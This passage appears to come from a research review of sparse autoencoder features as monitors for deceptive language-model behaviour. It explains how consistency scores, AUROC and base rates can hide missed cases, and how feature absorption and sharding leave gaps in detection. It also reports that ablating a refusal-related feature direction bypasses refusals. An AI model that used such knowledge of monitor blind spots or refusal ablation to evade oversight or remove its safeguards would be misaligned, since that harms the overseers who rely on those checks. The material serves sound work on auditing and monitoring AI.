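Feature A looks far better to anyone who inspects activating examples. We could score both features with a text version of the MonoSemanticity score, assuming that every firing is equally strong and that similarity is 0.8 between any two deceptive responses and 0.1 between all other pairs. Feature A then scores 0.8. Feature B scores 0.11, because fewer than 1% of its pairs consist of two deceptive responses. A researcher who kept only features with high scores would discard B.

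A reviewer with time to read 1,000 responses should prefer feature B. They would find 95 deceptive responses by reading everything B flags. Feature A flags only 10 responses, all of them deceptive, so the reviewer would have to choose the other 990 without guidance. Choosing them at random would add 0.09 deceptive responses on average.

This depends on how much time the reviewer has, though. Every alarm from A is real, while B produces between nine and ten false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who takes B's alarms in random order would have to read about 105 responses to find as many real cases as A finds in 10. Precise features save reviewers' time, and a reviewer with both features would start with the responses A flags.

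A's usefulness also depends on what the auditor wants to know. A single confirmed case is enough to establish that the model deceives users at all, and A provides one immediately. But A is a poor measure of how often the model deceives users, because it counts only a tenth of the deceptive responses. Finding no cases with A is also only weak evidence that there are none. If a smaller sample contained five deceptive responses, and A had an independent 10% chance of detecting each, it would miss all five 59% of the time.

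### Testing the metrics themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes an experiment that shows which metrics have this blind spot. The paper examines how researchers check a written explanation of a neuron or feature. It shows that methods from 19 studies look very different but nearly all compare two lists. One list gives the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the concept in the explanation is present in that input.

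Their small example is a neuron that fires on pets: it is active on three pictures of dogs and cats, and silent on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the pictures that activate it, the explanations "pet" and "animal" both get full marks. "Animal" loses marks only if the scoring also includes the animals that didn't activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics by corrupting the concept labels. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of inputs labelled as containing the concept by adding labels at random. A unit that had matched the concept perfectly would then miss half the labelled cases. In the missing labels test, they removed half the labels at random, which would turn half of that unit's firings into false alarms. A reliable metric should give a lower score after either change. They ran both tests on real units from vision and language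 models and on simulated units. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units every time.

Like Paulo and colleagues' detection test, these metrics use the unit's firing as the ground truth, so their precision and recall are swapped relative to those of the unit as a detector. The table gives results on real units, using precision and recall in the detector's sense.

| Metric | Units whose score fell after extra labels (more misses) | Units whose score fell after missing labels (more false alarms) |
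|---|---|---|
| Precision, from strongly activating inputs only | 0% | 98.7% |
| Sensitivity | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Correlation, on half top and half random inputs | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| AUROC, concept as predictor of firing | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| AUROC, firing as predictor of concept | 99.99% | 52.8% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Correlation, on uniformly sampled inputs | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The 0% in the top row agrees with the formal argument. Adding missed cases never changed the score, because the score is not calculated from them. The correlation results matter more for current practice. Many auto-interpretability tests draw half their examples from the strongest activations and half at random. Correlation often failed to fall with that sampling, but it passed easily with uniform sampling.

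In practice, a feature is more likely to miss a whole type of lie than a random scattering of lies. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random additions with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew. Correlation was best at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect, while rating only strongly activating inputs scored 0.67.

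The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and IoU is the Jaccard index of $F$ and $T$. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. The two features above show why this matters to an auditor. Feature A has an F1 of 0.18, an IoU of 0.100 and a correlation of 0.32, while B has 0.17, 0.095 and 0.30. A scores slightly higher on all three, although a reviewer with a day to spend would find nine times as many deceptive responses using B. These metrics penalise misses, but they use a fixed weighting of misses against false alarms that may not suit the audit. Reporting precision and sensitivity separately avoids this problem.

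### Why a high AUROC is not enough either

B has a much higher AUROC than A, but AUROC isn't an obvious replacement for a consistency score because it has the opposite weakness. When firing predicts the concept, extra false alarms often don't lower AUROC, as the table shows.

Suppose a third feature, C, catches the same 95 deceptive responses as B but fires on 1% of harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.97, almost the same as B's. But 1% of 999,900 harmless responses is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of C's alarms are real. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random will find about nine deceptive responses, which is slightly worse than the result with A, whose AUROC is 0.55.

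The base rate causes this. With sensitivity $s$, false positive rate $r$ and base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + r(1-\pi)}$$

For feature C, where $s$ is 0.95 and $r$ is 0.01, precision falls steeply as deception becomes rarer:

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Precision | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 49% | 1 |
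| 0.1% | 8.7% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 105 |

The feature and its AUROC are the same in every row. Many test sets contain roughly as many deceptive examples as honest ones, and C would look excellent on any of them.

This problem is familiar outside interpretability. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) trace it to an intuitive but mistaken reading of specificity, which in statistics means the share of harmless cases on which a signal does not fire. Interpretability researchers often use the same word for precision, which makes the mistake easier. C's statistical specificity of 99% sounds strict, but it still produces many false alarms when the number of harmless cases is large, because C fires on 1% of them.

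A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, only 7.6% of its alerts were real. By the paper's calculation, that would drop to 0.4% if attacks made up 0.1% of cases. For a second detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, 23.8% of alerts were real at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%. The choice of harmless cases mattered about as much as the base rate, because several detectors fired more often on harmless cases that resembled attacks. A deception feature tested only against recipes and weather reports would likewise look more accurate than if it were tested against harmless text that resembles deception.

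So far each feature has been either on or off, which may understate C's usefulness. Real activations vary in strength, and a reviewer would read the strongest first. If C's strongest activations were mostly on deceptive responses, 1,000 readings could find far more than nine. AUROC doesn't show whether they are, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would produce more alarms than a reviewer could read. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor that used a model's activations together with observable information. Its AUROC was 0.957 on one test set, but it caught only 64% of true cases when the threshold was set to keep the false positive rate within 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%. It still did better than monitoring without activations. Even a 5% false positive rate would be far too high for behaviour as rare as the deception in the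 example, where about 1 alarm in 780 would be real.

AUROC is still a reasonable way to test whether a model's internal states separate truthful from deceptive answers at all, because that question doesn't require a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main measure for this purpose. The paper says deployed lie detectors need strict limits on false positives, and leaves measuring performance under those limits to future work.

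An auditor can also raise the base rate by checking only responses where deception is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends a similar approach for defences against deepfake attacks, where checking only high-value decisions makes each alarm more likely to be real. If an auditor could narrow the million responses to 10,000 that contained all the deceptive ones, perhaps those where the model reports on its own work, C's precision would rise from 0.9% to 49%. The same paper recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, because nobody is likely to know the exact one.

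### The wrong concept, or only part of it

A feature can also respond consistently to something other than what the auditor wants to detect. Suppose it fires on 5,000 of the million responses, and all 5,000 discuss lying, for example in summaries of spy films, advice about white lies, or the history of a famous fraud. If the model is just as likely to deceive users in these responses as in the others, the feature will fire, on average, on 0.5% of deceptive responses (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of non-deceptive ones (its false positive rate). Its AUROC would be 0.50, no better than guessing.

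Yet this feature might be perfectly consistent, firing on every response about lying and on nothing else. It could also do well on a test of its sensitivity to the description "lying", because most text that fits the description is about lying. Templeton and colleagues had this problem in mind when they distinguished knowing about lies from telling them. To find out whether features labelled as deception fire when a model actually deceives someone, we need to test them on examples of such deception.

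A behaviour may also be spread across several features, with no single feature covering all of it. Suppose there are 100 deceptive responses, and each of ten features fires on a different ten of them and on nothing else. Each feature would be perfectly consistent but have a sensitivity of 10%, while a detector that flagged a response when any of the ten fired would catch all 100. Consistent features would then work very well as parts of a detector, but someone would have to work out which ten to combine out of millions.

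SAE training can encourage features to divide concepts in this way. Tian and colleagues describe one form of this, called absorption, in which a mathematics feature does not fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. Suppose mathematics and algebra have perpendicular directions of length one, and a text on algebra contains one unit of each. Using both features takes a total activation of 2. A single algebra feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild exactly the same vector with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the sparsity penalty in the loss function. The mathematics feature still fires only on mathematics, so its precision is unharmed, but it now misses algebra. A general deception feature could miss a common type of lie for the same reason.

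Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern that they call feature sharding, in which features with similar directions fire in different contexts. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations made the same target word more likely on most prompts, by a similar amount. But someone monitoring only one of the features would have missed most of the other's firings.

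There are signs of this in larger models too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers examined brain-science text that did not activate Claude 3 Sonnet's brain-science feature, and found another feature that seemed to fire very close to the word "brain". Different sets of features responded to different kinds of relevant passage. Anthropic concluded that one feature's sensitivity does not represent how well the whole SAE captures a concept. This supports the case for SAEs as a whole, but not for judging a detector by how consistent a single feature is.

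### If features matched concepts one to one

The best objection to this argument is that it treats a feature as an arbitrary set of firings, when SAEs are supposed to recover the model's own concepts. If SAEs did that perfectly, a consistent feature would also be a good detector. In the ideal Zhang and Wang describe, each feature represents one concept, each concept has one feature, and the features cover all the concepts.

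Suppose the ideal holds and the model represents "I am deceiving the user" as one of its concepts. Coverage means that some feature must represent this concept whenever the model deceives someone. It must be the same feature every time, because no concept has two features, and it fires on nothing else, because each feature has only one concept. An auditor who found a consistent feature that fired on one deception, and correctly identified its concept, would have a perfect detector.

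The reasoning is valid, but it needs more than consistency:

- The model must represent the behaviour as a single concept, at the level of generality that interests the auditor.
- The features must cover every concept, and every instance of it. A mathematics feature that stays silent on algebra doesn't qualify.
- No concept may be divided among several features.
- No feature may mix concepts.

Consistency scores test only the last of these. Full coverage and having one feature per concept are what ensure that the feature won't miss cases, and a score for a single feature measures neither.

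Both conditions look doubtful for current SAEs. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah points out that the largest of those SAEs had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, most of them very rare. As for one feature per concept, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of feature pairs with closely aligned directions fired in largely separate places.

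Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features, each a direction. With a real network, an SAE's poor results could be the model's fault, because the model may not store concepts as directions. The artificial data removed that possibility but kept some complications of real data, such as features that tend to occur together and features that occur only alongside a more general one. They then treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best.

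The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. This gives the one-to-one reply some support, because it shows that SAE features detect fairly well on data built to suit them. Supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the same data, though they had the advantage of labels. The SAEs also had only 4,096 features, too few to give every true feature its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this limit deliberately because, they argued, SAEs for real language models are always too small as well. In simpler conditions, one of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered nearly all the true features in their artificial data, but it did not do so in the version with realistic frequencies.

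Even the rarest features in SynthSAEBench had a base rate of about 1 in 2,000, five times that of deception in the worked example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that allowing more features to be active at once raised sensitivity and lowered precision. Consistency scores are higher for more precise features, so the SAE with the most consistent features could miss more cases than another SAE would.

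## How often do consistent features miss cases they should catch?

Most consistent features that are common enough to test do catch most new cases of the kind they already fire on, but a minority miss at least half. Tian and colleagues measured this by generating new cases for each feature, because nobody has a list of the ones it misses. Their method has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of ordinary text for passages that activate the feature, and keep 15 short extracts: the ten strongest, and five more from a sample that favours strong activations.
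2. Show the extracts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it for ten new ones of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model under study and record whether the feature fires.
4. Take the share of new texts on which it fires as the feature's sensitivity.

GPT-4.1-mini gets no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such descriptions were often too general.

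A low score could still mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare single texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators judged as indistinguishable from the examples 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. So the features were missing cases, although the generator probably caused a few of the failures.

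The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of its features, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. The correlation between sensitivity and auto-interpretability was only 0.24, so a high auto-interpretability score is a weak predictor of how many cases a feature misses. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on auto-interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight never fired on the new texts, though the generator may have caused three of these failures by putting the relevant words at the very start, with no context before them.

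Each feature was tested on only ten texts, but chance can explain only a few of these failures. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 90% and the texts were independent, we would expect about two to score 0.5 or less. An auditor who picked one of these well-described features at random would therefore have roughly a 6% chance of getting one that misses at least half of the cases resembling its own examples.

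### What the filters removed

That 6% applies only to features that passed two filters. The first removed any feature with fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens. A deception feature that fires once in a million tokens would appear about twice, so the filter would remove it. The second removed any feature if more than a tenth of its examples no longer activated it after the researchers shortened them to about 20 tokens. This second filter excluded 51% of features in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in those with about a million.

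An auditor would want both of the excluded groups, because dangerous behaviours are often rare and a lie may be recognisable only from something much earlier in the conversation. Among the remaining features, sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often a feature fired (−0.06). That is mildly reassuring, but it may not hold for features too rare to enter the study.

Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tried. An auditor who wants features for rare concepts needs a large SAE, whose features will tend to be less sensitive.

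The test has another limit for detection, because it compares a feature only with texts like its own examples. If a feature fires only on lies about invoices, GPT-4.1-mini will write ten more lies about invoices. The feature could score 1.0 and still miss every other lie the model tells. To judge how much of a broader concept a feature covers, we need to know how SAEs divide concepts.

### How one concept ends up in several features

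Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They looked for features that fire on words beginning with a given letter, mainly in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. They compared the SAEs with linear probes on the model's raw activations, and no SAE matched the probes.

One SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and words starting with capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which several narrower features represent a concept that one feature could have represented. The sparsity penalty favors splitting here because it reduces the number of active features. If the SAE had one feature for the first letter and another for its case, both would have to be active on every such word. A lowercase "l" feature represents both the letter and the case,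 so only that feature has to be active.

Both of the L features are precise, but an auditor who monitored only one would miss every word of the other kind. Chanin and colleagues don't think this splitting is necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to find and combine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a harder case, in which a two-valued fact about position in a sentence was spread over at least ten features. These features fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts that had no obvious meaning, so nobody reading their examples would have known to group them.

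Feature absorption leaves a general feature that misses some of the cases it should catch. Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with S that had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe for words beginning with S classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature was about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's direction as the general feature was, but about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the same information.

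To find out whether the model relied on that information, the researchers switched off the "short" feature. This damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, switching the feature off made no significant difference. So the model was getting the initial S from a feature whose activating examples all show the word "short". An auditor reading those examples would have no reason to think the feature had anything to do with spelling in general.

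A toy model shows how much training gains from such gaps. Chanin and colleagues made artificial data in which a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The two directions are arranged like those of mathematics and algebra in the earlier example, and two SAEs can rebuild the data exactly:

| | Each concept has its own feature | The specific feature absorbs the general one |
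|---|---|---|
| Activation when only the general concept is present | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation when both are present | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |
| Sensitivity of the general feature | 100% | 80% |
| Precision of the general feature | 100% | 100% |

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by about a tenth and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this data absorbed the general feature, but it recovered all the features correctly when they occurred independently. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, but not that the best possible SAE would absorb. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a later derivation, which covers one family of idealised solutions, doesn't prove this either.

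Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, but how much there is remains uncertain. They expect their rates to be too low because they count a case only if the main features for a letter are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand, with no estimate of false positives. The "short" case is convincing because the researchers intervened on the model directly. The rates are more useful for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many cases a given feature misses.

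Feature sharding leaves similar gaps. In Zhang and Wang's example, the features for "the" and for possessives have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder weights, which determine when they fire, have a similarity of only 0.21. An auditor monitoring only the first feature would have caught 86% of the tokens on which at least one of them fired, and an auditor monitoring only the second would have caught 16%.

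Sharding doesn't increase the sparsity penalty as long as only one shard is active at a time. It can even reduce the penalty if the context also needs to be represented. Zhang and Wang imagine an SAE with separate features for colour in different contexts, so that one active feature represents both the colour and the context. They add that some training methods penalise features that never fire, and sharding gives spare features something to represent. They found that in 15.3% of feature pairs with closely aligned directions, one feature fired mostly where the other already did, so it would add little to a monitor. Pairs that fired in mostly separate places were more common, and for those an auditor would need both features.

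### A partial repair

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to discourage splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has its features in a fixed order and must rebuild each activation several times, using only the first $m$ features each time. Leaving out a standard auxiliary term, the loss is

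$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the version rebuilt from the first $m$ features. In the main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, $m$ took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A separate rule limits how many features are active on average.

Suppose the feature for initial S is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" is in the last group. Four of the five reconstructions then represent "short" without its own feature. If the S feature didn't fire on "short", the error would rise in all four, and this would outweigh the benefit in the fifth.

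Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard one that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. Both had 40 features active on an average token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

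This is a large improvement with a modest drawback, and Bussmann and colleagues reasonably conclude that absorption results from the training objective and is not a fundamental barrier. They saw the same improvement in a small model trained on children's stories. There, a standard SAE's feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE was large enough to have a separate feature for that name. The Matryoshka SAE learned a feature for Lily while keeping the general feature intact.

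The Matryoshka features scored about as well on auto-interpretability as the BatchTopK features, even though the absorption rates differed by a factor of ten. A researcher comparing the two designs on that score alone would have had little reason to choose the one whose features missed fewer cases.

The Matryoshka loss protects a general feature only from features in later groups, because two features in the same group are always available together. Early groups tend to fill up with broad and frequent concepts, so a general deception feature, which would be broad but possibly rare, might come too late in the order to get much protection. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, like the other designs, lost sensitivity as they grew wider. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the Matryoshka design doesn't guarantee the same useful features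 from one training run to the next.

### Concepts with no feature at all

An SAE may also have no feature for the concept an auditor cares about. Templeton and colleagues observed that SAEs learn common concepts first, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model of why. Suppose that concept $i$ is present with probability $p_i$. Whenever it is present, the loss is 1 if the SAE has no feature for it and $\lambda$, the sparsity price, if it does. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

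$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a feature lowers the training loss by 0.0009 if its concept occurs on one token in a thousand, and by a thousandth of that if its concept occurs on one token in a million. An SAE with room for $N$ features therefore achieves the lowest loss when its features represent the $N$ most common concepts, however important the others are.

On this model a larger SAE would always reach rarer concepts, but it may instead use much of its extra capacity on common concepts that vary continuously. The activations for such a concept may lie on a curve or surface rather than along one line. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius one, and the SAE reconstructs them exactly from evenly spaced features. A point halfway between two neighboring features needs a total activation of 1.41 with four features, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. Adding features therefore makes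 the description sparser, as measured by total activation, and if the concept is common enough, the benefit can exceed that of adding a feature for a rare concept.

In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with just one common concept of this kind, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra features levelled off early. If real activations are similar, the problem may not arise. Still, some evidence suggests that enlarging SAEs is inefficient in practice. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts.

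The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. An older SAE design was more stable across starting weights. Some of the unshared features may be different ways of dividing the same concepts, but an auditor who finds no feature for a behaviour in one SAE shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

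### Choosing the training text

The text used to train an SAE is the easiest of these factors to control. The forum report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests its effect on refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The report compares two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on the same number of tokens from chatbot conversations.

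Earlier research had already found a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The chat-trained SAE had a feature close to this direction, which fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the web-trained SAE seemed to be about harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb". It took more than 32 of the web-trained SAE's features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat-trained SAE did.

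In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat-trained feature's direction from the model also bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. So the feature's direction affects whether the model refuses, but the test doesn't measure how many harmful requests activate the feature.

General quality measures reflected the difference only weakly. On chat data, the web-trained SAE explained 75% of the variance in the model's activations, and the chat-trained one explained 81%. The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat data with the base model, before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model. These results come from one small model and a single SAE per condition, but they fit the frequency rule, since harmful instructions are presumably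 much rarer in web text than in chatbot conversations.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) turned the same idea into a method for rare concepts. The method starts with a small set of examples, searches a large body of text for similar passages, and trains an existing SAE further on them. For physics, 9,200 tokens of examples led to 13.9 million tokens of training text. The resulting SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text. A word counted as covered if a feature made it more likely in the model's output, so the result shows better coverage but not that any feature fires on every relevant passage.

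Muhamed and colleagues also tried replacing the average loss with a "tilted" one, which gives more weight to the texts that the SAE rebuilds worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss on text $i$, and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose nine common texts have a loss of 1 and one rare text has a loss of 3. The average is 1.2, but with $t = 5$ the tilted loss is 2.54, and training lowers it most by reducing the loss on the rare text. Muhamed and colleagues report that tilted training favours recall over precision. They recommend it for detecting potentially harmful behaviour, and prefer ordinary training for precise control over a concept.

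For a behaviour that an auditor can already name, this is probably better than training an ever larger SAE on general text. But it needs examples to start from, so it can't supply a feature for a behaviour nobody suspects, or for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

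## Do higher scores predict more useful features?

In language models, higher interpretability scores go with slightly more useful features, at least for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs of about 16,000 features each, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). It scored each SAE on interpretability and steering, then checked whether the two scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

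### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in an earlier version of the paper. The interpretability score comes from a detection test like Paulo and colleagues'. A language model describes a feature from 15 passages, then predicts which of 14 further passages activate it. Four of the 14 are chosen because they activate the feature and ten are chosen at random, so a model that always answered "no" would usually get ten right, or 71%. An SAE's score is the average over 100 of its features.

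For steering, the researchers added each feature's direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. They used five instructions to choose the best of six strengths and five others to score the result. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept in the feature's description ($C$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The answer's score is the harmonic mean

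$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any rating is zero. The lowest score above zero is therefore 1, for an answer rated 1 on all three. Average scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17, so at least 83% of the steered answers scored zero. Most features, interpretable or not, hardly steered at all.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Take any two SAEs. The pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better, and discordant if it steers worse. Leaving ties aside,

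$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{share concordant} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Tau was 0.298 across the 90 SAEs, which means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 2,600 of the 4,005 pairs, or 65%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for tau runs from 0.16 to 0.42, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

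The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active features per token | Tau | Share of pairs concordant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's value is clearly distinguishable from zero. Still, researchers mostly use SAEs with 20 to 200 active features, so the top half of the table, which favours the scores, is more relevant.

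The tau of 0.298 may overstate the link between the two scores, for two reasons. First, sparsity could affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average tau fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Second, both tests use the same written description of each feature. If the description is wrong, the judge will predict activations badly and will also look for the wrong concept in the steered text, so both scores will fall even if the feature is fine.

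### What happens with the features that steer best

Most features barely steer the model, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether these were obscuring a stronger link among the features that do. To find promising features, they amplified each one after a neutral opening ("From my experience,") and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. The final version of their measure is the negative logarithm of the most likely token's probability, which falls from 0.69 to 0.11 when that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Features that changed this measure a lot in either direction became candidates, and for each SAE the researchers kept the group of candidates that steered best.

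| Model | Average steering score, all features | After selection by an older method | After selection by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Steering scores at least doubled, but their correlation with interpretability almost disappeared. Tau was 0.08, meaning that the more interpretable member of a pair also had the higher steering score in 54% of pairs, and the confidence interval included zero. The 2025 version instead compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, and that tau was −0.07, also indistinguishable from zero.

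Wang and colleagues' result shows that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor predictor of how well its best features steer. The steering score now came from a few selected features, but the interpretability score was still the SAE's average over 100 features drawn at random. Wang and colleagues go further than this analysis supports when they conclude that interpretability makes no difference to how well the best features steer, and may even be a drawback. Finding out whether those features are more or less interpretable than others would require scoring them individually. Keeping the best of several small groups also selects partly for luck, which adds noise and pushes tau towards zero.

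Despite this objection, someone who wants a feature that steers the model should still test what features do to its output. Zhang and Wang treat monosemanticity as one of several necessary conditions for a good set of features, but not as sufficient for causal use, because a feature can represent a concept clearly without later layers using it.

An auditor who only wants to detect a problem doesn't need a feature that has a causal effect, so a weak link between scores and steering doesn't imply a weak one between scores and detection. The weak link with steering does undermine the broader assumption that easily described features will also be useful for other purposes.

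### Other tasks, and how well researchers measure them

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, looked at a wider range of uses by running eight tests on more than 200 SAEs. They found that gains on the usual proxy measures, mainly sparsity and reconstruction error, do not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs at a given sparsity, but did best on several of the tests that use known concepts.

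As their SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, auto-interpretability generally rose and absorption got worse in every design, though absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. So the average feature became easier to describe, while general features, at least those for first letters, missed more of the cases they should have detected. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs have less sensitive features.

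A third measure, spurious correlation removal, also fell with size for most designs. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, so that it learns a person's gender along with their profession. They then delete the few features most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession recovers. An auditor might want to do something similar, and at first glance this appears to be another case of a practical measure falling while interpretability rises.

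But the measure is doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial data where the true features are known. An SAE built to be perfect scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On a real language model, some SAEs' scores fell the longer they trained, even at the standard setting of ten deletions. Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for 20 deletions, but these failures still make the decline with size weak evidence. The absorption result is safer to rely on, although Chanin didn't audit that measure.

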